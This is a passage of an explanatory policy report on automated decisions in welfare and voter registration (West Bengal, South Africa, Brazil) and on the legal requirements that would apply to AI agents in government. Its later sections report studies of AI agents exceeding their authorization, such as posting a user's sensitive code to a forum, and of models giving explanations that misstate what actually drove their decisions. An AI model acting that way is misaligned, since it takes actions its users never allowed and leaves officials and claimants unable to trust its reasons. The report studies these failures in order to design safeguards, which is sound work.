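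| 6.0 million | Cases left for the judges | 2.4 | 4,400 |
| 3.0 million | Half of those | 4.8 | 2,200 |
| 1.0 million | A much narrower rule | 14 | 730 |

So even this unusually large effort could have given a short hearing to only about a million people.

### What the appeals found

The judges found more than 3.2 million people eligible and nearly 2.7 million ineligible, according to results released on 7 April and reported in News On AIR's *EC releases full voter list under judicial review in West Bengal* (2026). The Commission could fairly have cited this as support for the software, since independent judges had rejected almost half of the people still in doubt.

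The appeals suggest that many of those rejections were wrong. *West Bengal SIR* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports official figures showing that by 7 August the tribunals had put 75,443 people on the list and kept 7,339 off it, a success rate of 91% for voters. If the same share of all 2.7 million rejections was wrong, the judges excluded about 2.5 million eligible people. The true number may be well below that, because people with strong cases may have appealed first and the figures may include some failed objections to other voters. Rechecking a random sample of those rejections would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so.

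The high success rate is still more informative than the failed appeals over South Africa's grant, because a tribunal that often overturns decisions can evidently correct mistakes. The tribunals also had more time. If all 19 sat every weekday from 13 April, each decided about 51 cases a day, or roughly one every nine minutes. Better documents may also have helped.

*SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* (Jain, 2026) reports that five voters told the Supreme Court in October that they had received neither a notice nor a reasoned order. The court hasn't ruled on their complaint, but it is plausible, because a judge deciding 200 cases a day would struggle to write reasons for any of them. In Bihar, the Commission's own instructions had required a notice stating the grounds and a reasoned decision.

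### Two million people without an answer

The tribunals decided almost no appeals before West Bengal voted on 23 and 29 April. By 13 April there were more than 3.4 million appeals, some from deleted voters and the rest from people objecting to someone else's inclusion. Deleted voters who had appealed asked the Supreme Court to restore their names while they waited. SCC Online's *WB SIR* (2026) reports that the court did not let them vote while their appeals were pending, but allowed those who won by 21 April to vote in the first phase and those who won by 27 April to vote in the second.

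The court reasoned that if deleted voters could vote while they appealed, objectors could demand that voters on the list be barred while the objections were pending. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the judges could have treated everyone alike by letting all who had been on the old list vote until a tribunal ruled against them. The drawbacks are that some ineligible people would have voted and the court would have set aside millions of decisions that judges had just made. But those decisions had taken about two minutes each, and the court did not yet have evidence of how many were right.

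| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged for a discrepancy, 19 January | 13.6 million |
| Undecided when the list came out, 28 February | 6.0 million |
| Found ineligible by judges, 7 April | 2.7 million |
| Appeals against deletion, by November | 2.2 million |
| Restored by tribunals, to 7 August | 75,443 |
| Restored in time to vote in April | 1,607 |

The last figure adds 139 people reportedly restored for the first phase to 1,468 for the second, from Biswas (2026), *Only 1,468 voters restored for Bengal’s final phase rolls*. The total is about one in 1,700 of the people the judges had rejected. Majibar Rahman, a history teacher, ran a polling station in the second phase but could not vote.

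Turnout in the first phase was nearly 93%, a record. Sen (2026), in *West Bengal Assembly Election*, attributes this partly to the revision, which had removed about 12% of the names, mostly for reasons other than these flags. If 82 of every 100 people on the old list had voted, removing 12 non-voters would raise turnout to 93% with no extra votes.

The appeals have moved slowly since. In August the court heard that 80% of them objected to other people's inclusion, Jain reports, but in November it heard that deleted voters had filed 2.2 million of the 3.8 million appeals. On 23 November, Roy's *West Bengal SIR* reports, the court ordered the tribunals to hear deleted voters' appeals first and postpone the others, and told the Commission to add tribunals. The order came two weeks before municipal elections on 7 December, and Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* reports a lawyer's claim that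 more than 200,000 people in Kolkata alone were still waiting.

Roy reports that in August the judges said the appeals should end before the 2029 national election. At the pace of the first four months, clearing the 2.2 million would take about eight and a half years. Finishing by April 2029 would require about 67 tribunals, and four tribunal judges have already resigned.

Lawyers told the court that people deleted from the voter list were also losing subsidised food rations. According to Roy, the judges said the case concerned only the voter list and sent that complaint to the Calcutta High Court. This is a reasonable way to keep a case manageable, but wrong flags in the election database may now be causing ration shops to wrongly refuse people, who would have to persuade a separate court.

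### Correct the flagging rule before adding deciders

Adding judges shortened the wait but did not reduce the number of cases. If Divan was right that minor spelling differences caused more than half of the discrepancies, accepting known spelling variants would have avoided about 6.8 million notices and their hearings. He represented the state government, which opposed the revision, so his estimate calls for caution. But a booth officer in Kolkata separately estimated that half the voters summoned in his area did not need to come.

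Increasing the number of judges from 250 to 700 multiplied the time available per case by 2.8, while halving the number of flagged voters would have doubled it. But the Supreme Court could not keep tripling the number of judges, who spent some 30,000 working days that would otherwise have gone to other court cases. Combining the two measures would have multiplied their effects, giving the 700 judges nearly five minutes per case.

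Fewer false flags also mean fewer exclusion errors. If judges decided 95% of cases correctly, which would be impressive at this speed, 50,000 of every million eligible voters the software flags would lose their vote. A better rule would not flag most of them, so they would not have to find old documents and give up a day's pay to defend their right to vote.

Officials could have tested the five rules by comparing 400 random flags from each with the original paper lists. At 15 minutes per flag, that would have taken 500 hours, or about a day for 63 people. The judges spent about 240,000 hours. If nine out of ten flags under a rule had proved false, the Commission could have dropped the rule, compared names in Bengali instead of in translation, or let booth officers who know the families clear the flags on the spot.

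The Commission could reasonably object that a looser rule would keep some ineligible people on the list. It could have limited that risk by starting with voters who had several discrepancies, such as a mismatched name and an impossible age. Hearings for a million such people might have been long enough to catch fraud that a two-minute check of papers is likely to miss.

In South Africa, the grants agency's lawyer warned that human decisions would cause administrative paralysis. West Bengal came close to that, but the cause was a program that sent officials 13.6 million doubtful cases, many of them probably trivial. An agency that wants to avoid this should control how many cases its program flags, and work out how many it can properly hear before issuing notices.

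The judges might have insisted on this in January, when Justice Bagchi raised the 15-year rule. They probably saw the flagging rules as a technical matter for the Commission and thought the election was too close to argue about them. But deciding whether "Md" and "Mohammed" are the same name doesn't require computer expertise. In September 2026, in a challenge to the same kind of notices in Delhi, the court did tell the Commission to examine whether it needed "additional filters" before sending them.

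No final judgment covers the West Bengal revision. On 27 May, in *Association For Democratic Reforms & Ors. versus Election Commission of India* (2026), two judges of the Supreme Court of India upheld the Bihar revision as constitutional and proportionate, but the Commission introduced the discrepancy category only after that revision. On 28 October, the court said it had never ruled on whether the category is lawful and had allowed it in West Bengal only as a temporary measure. By then the Commission had announced revisions in 16 more states.

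## Applying the requirements to AI agents

The software in the rulings so far followed steps that programmers had written in advance. It added up deposits, compared fingerprints or scored how similar two names were. An AI agent receives a goal in ordinary language, such as renewing the pensions due this month, and works out the steps itself. It may search several databases, write to a pensioner and change a record. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that such systems can shift discretion away from the officials who are accountable for it. An agency that switches to an agent must still meet the same legal requirements, but may find it much harder to prove that it does.

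### What governments use and what the law says

India has announced the most plans for using AI in government. EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) reports that officials have listed 762 problems that AI might solve, across 62 ministries and departments, with no date for turning them into projects. An official factsheet counted 20 public-sector AI systems in use and 62 prototypes in August 2026. IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026) describes plans for services that people could use by voice in their own language. The state of Uttar Pradesh is preparing to use AI in pensions, family benefits and scholarships, according to Prokerala's *AI support from education to pensions*.

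In the opinion article *India’s AI-Driven agent state needs a sustainable foundation*, Yadav (2026) writes that a true agent could check that someone qualifies for a subsidy, submit the application, follow it through the offices and tell the person when the money arrives. The tools Yadav reports as already running do less. In the state of Chhattisgarh, for example, software linked to several departments' databases warns applicants about common reasons for rejection before they apply.

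None of these reports mentions software that refuses or stops a benefit by itself. In the national rural jobs scheme, AI will look for irregularities while humans decide which projects to approve, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because Telangana's rules also left the final decision on ration cards to officials.

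Brazil's social security institute, INSS, grants some benefits automatically. In June 2026 the federal audit court, which checks public bodies and is not part of the judiciary, ordered INSS to change the system within 180 days. Brasil 247's *TCU determina que INSS adapte sistema de concessão automática de benefícios* (2026) reports that the software considered only employment records without problems, so workers could get a smaller benefit without learning that a faulty record was the cause. INSS must now pay the undisputed amount and tell workers which records to correct. The software follows fixed rules, but the same requirements would apply equally well to an AI agent.

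South Africa's education and home affairs departments and its police are introducing automated processes, according to *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Gaffley, 2026). Gaffley reads the High Court's grant ruling as a call to monitor automation, not to ban it. Gaffley's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, joined the appeal in that case.

In Kenya, data protection law matters more to a claimant than the 2025 national AI strategy. The 2021 data protection regulations already treat automated decisions on access to services as high-risk, so an agent that decided on benefits would need an impact assessment. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of a decision based solely on automated processing, but it doesn't require a human to carry out the review. India's information technology ministry issued AI governance guidelines in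 November 2025 (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), but guidelines alone don't give claimants an enforceable right.

None of the leading judgments from these countries concerns an AI agent, though a lower court may have decided a case that attracted little notice. The closest is the Colombian ruling on a judge who consulted ChatGPT, which supplied text but took no action. The court that issued the ruling also runs its own tool, PretorIA, which sorts about 4,500 *tutela* cases a day. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that its designers first meant it to make decisions, but it now works as a search engine and people choose the cases.

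The table separates what courts or statutes already demand from the further step for agents, which is an inference in every row.

| Requirement | Existing demand | Inferred step for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute with clear limits (Philippines, Kenya) | Technical limits that match the statute |
| Impact assessment | An assessment before launch (Kenya) | A further one after each model update |
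| Proportionality | No more data than the purpose needs (India, Jamaica) | Access only to the records each task needs |
| Check that fits the rule | Software must follow the legal definition (South Africa, under appeal) | A record of the fact and rule behind each decision |
| Equal treatment | No arbitrary distinctions (India, Jamaica) | Repeated runs of the same test cases |
| Measured errors | Courts weighed error figures but ordered no sample check (India, South Africa) | Random checks of approvals and refusals |
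| Another way in | In-person applications (South Africa, under appeal); alternatives for disabled people (India) | A person whom claimants can reach without using the agent |
| Notice and reasons | Notice, a chance to answer, and reasons (all three common-law systems above) | Reasons that rest on checkable facts; an official decides every refusal |
| Disclosure | Source code, unless release would cause specific harm (Colombia) | Model version, instructions, permissions and logs |
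| Orders that work | Correction or deletion of records (Kenya) | The ability to undo an agent's actions |

### Powers that the software enforces

Courts have struck down systems that no statute authorized. An AI agent may exceed its statutory authority in a particular case even when the statute itself is valid.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it, and more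 reasoning effort made almost no difference.

The rate in a pension office would probably be lower, because the tasks came from known failures and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. An agency can make them impossible by limiting the agent's account. For example, the account could let a renewal agent read pension and death records, approve a renewal and draft a letter, but not stop a payment or open a tax file. A written instruction not to stop payments is much weaker. Kenya's government promised not to collect DNA, and the High Court still voided the provision that allowed it to. A judge might treat an agent's instructions the same way if its account still lets it stop payments.

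Narrow access also protects privacy. The Aadhaar majority was reassured that agencies kept their records in separate databases. An agent that can search all of them can compile a profile of someone in seconds, even if nobody merges the databases.

The agency also has to know who is legally making the decision. In the West Bengal voter case, India's Supreme Court confirmed that only registration officers could decide and that observers could only assist. If a pensions law gives the decision to a particular officer, an agent can probably only assist until the legislature changes the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a department whose accountable official cannot tell which agents are acting, under whose authority or on what data. A register listing each agent, its statutory power and a responsible official would prevent this.

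Some mistakes will get through, so the agency must be able to reverse them. Before an agent changes a record, the system should save the old entry and log the time, the model version and the legal power used. When the court at Garissa gave Kenya's government 60 days to remove citizens from refugee databases, officials first had to find the wrong entries. A log would make such entries quick to find. But reversing a decision can't restore the meals a family missed because its pension stopped, so an agent should not stop a payment until an official approves it.

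### Updates to the model

An agency usually rents its model from a company that replaces it every few months. Officials give the new model the same instructions and expect the same behaviour.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu et al., 2026) tested that expectation. It gave three open models identical instructions, background and memories, then presented them with workplace dilemmas in which someone usually pressed them to break a rule. The models followed the rule in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. Rerunning the same model changed its compliance rate by less than one percentage point, but switching models changed it by up to 3.3 points. Every model had answered beforehand that it would comply, so asking a new model whether it will follow the pension rules is almost useless as a test.

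Those swaps were between different companies' models, so they resemble a change of supplier more than a routine update. The evidence on routine updates is thinner. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from one model passed every test one day and failed one of them the next.

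An agency can specify a fixed model version in the contract and test each update before using it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, and counting how often the outcome differs. Someone has to review the differences, though some may be improvements. The test needs many cases, because even if 1,000 typical cases show no change, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases), or 3,000 people in a million. With 10,000 cases, the upper limit falls to about 300 in a million.

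Kenya's 2021 judgment required an assessment before the government issued cards and did not discuss updates. One can infer that an update that changes who gets paid creates a new risk and should be assessed again. Applying Kenya's sixty-day consultation to every update would be unworkable for a model that changes monthly, and could delay repairs. The original assessment could instead set a limit on how much outcomes may shift. Each update would then need a short written assessment with the test results, and a full assessment only if the shift exceeded the limit.

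### The same facts, a different answer

A fixed program that adds up bank deposits gives the same total every time, even if it is answering the wrong question, but a language model may not be as consistent. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite American consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, regions, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

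Some rewrites changed a fact that mattered, but results were also unstable for rewrites in which independent checks found no such change. Educated and wealthier styles did slightly better, though no gap between groups exceeded half a percentage point. The larger problem was that individual results depended partly on luck, and an audit that compares only group averages would have passed these systems anyway.

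An AI agent can act differently even when the wording of its input stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about being cautious with controlled drugs.

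An agency's past decisions can also lead an AI agent to repeat its errors. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models that saw earlier decisions next to the written rules. In four of seven models, new decisions shifted towards the earlier outcomes, and one model repeated the error when those outcomes were wrong. Telling that model how to treat the past cases did not remove the effect. The researchers invented the cases and chose close calls, so the effect on ordinary files may be weaker. Still, an agent that learned from Telangana's cancelled cards could keep cancelling similar ones.

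Human officials are inconsistent too. The best evidence for AI on this point is *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeated with GPT-5 an experiment about a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had run with human judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. But the experiment supplied the facts and had a correct legal answer. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), which asks models to work through insurance claims, six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. A pension renewal is probably closer to an insurance claim, because the hard part is often working out what the documents show.

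The agency should leave arithmetic and fixed limits to ordinary code and use the agent to read documents. Before launch and after each update, it should run every test case several times, in different wordings and in each language claimants use. In daily work, it could rerun any case the agent flags and show the official both answers if they differ, though matching answers can still be wrong. The record also has to show which fact and which rule led to the flag. In the South African grant case, the record would have read "deposit of R1,000, limit R624", and a reader would have seen at once that nobody had asked what the money was for.

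### Reasons that may not be the cause

An agent can write a fluent explanation for each refusal, but that explanation may not describe what produced the result. Pasting it into the notice could therefore misstate the reason for the refusal.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models by asking other models to predict their answers to slightly altered cases, with and without their written explanations. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, and around 7% for the strongest models, were so misleading that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one dilemma about a car heading for pedestrians, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes.

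An auditor can test whether a fact caused an agent's decision by deleting it from the record and running the agent again. If the agent still flags the pensioner after the car is deleted from the file, the car was not the reason. Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which changes to a request would change the answer. Editing the request and running it again was a much better way to find causes. One model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables.

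Courts cannot see into an official's mind either, and they usually ask whether the stated ground is true and lawful. The refusal notice should therefore name the record, its date and the rule, and an official should confirm that the record and rule support the refusal. The agent can translate the notice into the pensioner's language. It should not supply the justification, because *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that plausible legal reasoning can hide a bias learned in training. The Kenyan and South African statutes directly require reasons. The rule that an official must decide each refusal is an inference from the Colombian judgment, which concerned judges.

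A tired official will probably find a paragraph of confident reasoning harder to resist than a bare score, so it is more important for officials to record their own view first.

Disclosure could be easier than with older software in one respect, because the instructions that steer an agent are in ordinary language and a claimant's lawyer could read them without a programmer. The CoronApp ruling covered source code, but its reasoning seems to apply to these instructions too. The instructions alone are not enough, because the model's training also shapes its behaviour, and the supplier will usually refuse to release the model. A requester should also ask for the model version, the agent's permissions, the log of its actions and the test results.

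### A pension office with an agent

Suppose an agent handles 1,000,000 pension renewals a month. It approves 960,000 clear cases and flags the other 40,000, or 4%. A quarter of the flags are wrong, so 10,000 people who are entitled to their pension are at risk every month. These figures are invented.

Reviewing every renewal for 15 minutes would take about 1,667 officials, each working 150 hours a month. If the agent approves the clear cases, 40,000 reviews remain, which would take 10,000 hours, or about 67 officials. The office should check a random sample of the approvals. If 400 checks find no mistake, at most about 0.75% of the approvals are wrong, or 7,200 pensions.

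Suppose the office has only 12 officials. If they review every flagged file, they have 2.7 minutes for each, close to what the West Bengal judges had. If they spend 15 minutes on each file, they finish 7,200 by the end of the month and leave 32,800 unread.

The next table compares the choices, assuming that officials correctly keep 95% of entitled pensioners when they have 15 minutes and 50% when they have under three minutes.

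| Payments during review | Officials and time per file | Entitled people unpaid while they wait | Entitled people refused after review | Ineligible people paid while they wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12, at 2.7 minutes | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Stopped | 12, at 15 minutes | 10,000, of whom 8,200 are still waiting at month's end | 90 | 0 |
| Stopped | 67, at 15 minutes | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
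| Continued | 12, at 15 minutes | 0 | 90 | 30,000, of whom 24,600 are still waiting at month's end |
| Continued | 67, at 15 minutes | 0 | 500 | 30,000 |

Continuing payments during a review removes the harm of waiting. With more staff alone, people would still go without money for days or weeks, even if the review were quick. The 90 refusals in two of the rows look better than 500 only because officials have read fewer files.

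Paying ineligible people during the review costs at most 3% of the monthly pension bill if officials finish within the month. With 12 officials, the queue and the cost grow every month. The treasury bears this cost rather than pensioners, and only the treasury can hire more officials. The hiring should also be easy to justify, because an official who reads 600 files a month will find about 450 people who do not qualify. Ending those pensions saves far more than a salary unless the pensions are very small.

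As officials remove ineligible people, the number of correct flags will fall, but the same faulty records may keep producing wrong ones. If correct flags fell from 30,000 to 5,000 a month and the 10,000 wrong ones stayed, two thirds of all flags would be wrong. The office should therefore store each official's finding so that the same mismatch does not trigger another flag the next month, and it should regularly measure the share of wrong flags. South Africa's monthly grant checks did not store earlier findings in this way.

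### Agents that help people claim

The same technology could find people whom older systems wrongly refused. An agent could reread rejected files, pick out those refused because of a single deposit or an old job record, and ask an official to look again. The agency can give an agent much more freedom to propose payments than to stop them, because a mistaken suggestion takes up 15 minutes of an official's time, while a mistaken refusal deprives someone of a pension. Brazil's INSS would be a good place to start, since the audit court has already told it to alert workers to faulty records. *Previdência quer concessão automática de benefício após recurso favorável do INSS* (Tomazelli, 2026) reports that the social security ministry also wants INSS to carry out successful appeals automatically, which would not cause any refusals.

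Agents can also help claimants. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists burdens that agents could reduce, such as understanding the rules, filling in forms, collecting documents and keeping track of deadlines. A South African whose claim was refused over money for a relative's burial could describe what happened by voice and get a clear appeal to send. But a clearer appeal helps only if the reviewer may consider new evidence, and South Africa's tribunal could not.

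An agent that rereads refused applications will not find people who never applied, and people without a phone still need an office to visit. Someone who relies on a personal agent also risks it exceeding its instructions, perhaps by making a claim they never intended.

AI agents that help people file claims could overwhelm the offices that handle them. Schmitz and colleagues found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in requests to AI. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-written claims, and requests for a Brazilian disability benefit have grown more complex. The researchers caution that their method cannot prove AI caused the surges. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Some of the extra claims will be valid ones that the old paperwork had discouraged.

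Governments can respond fastest with fees, limits on requests or compulsory visits, all of which burden poor people most. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing earlier, partly by building digital identity into the most exposed services so that an office can tell who is behind a request. That is a sensible defence against agents that file claims for no identifiable person. But if the identity check becomes compulsory for welfare, the government has to justify it under the proportionality test, and people whose fingerprints the system cannot match will need another way to file an appeal.
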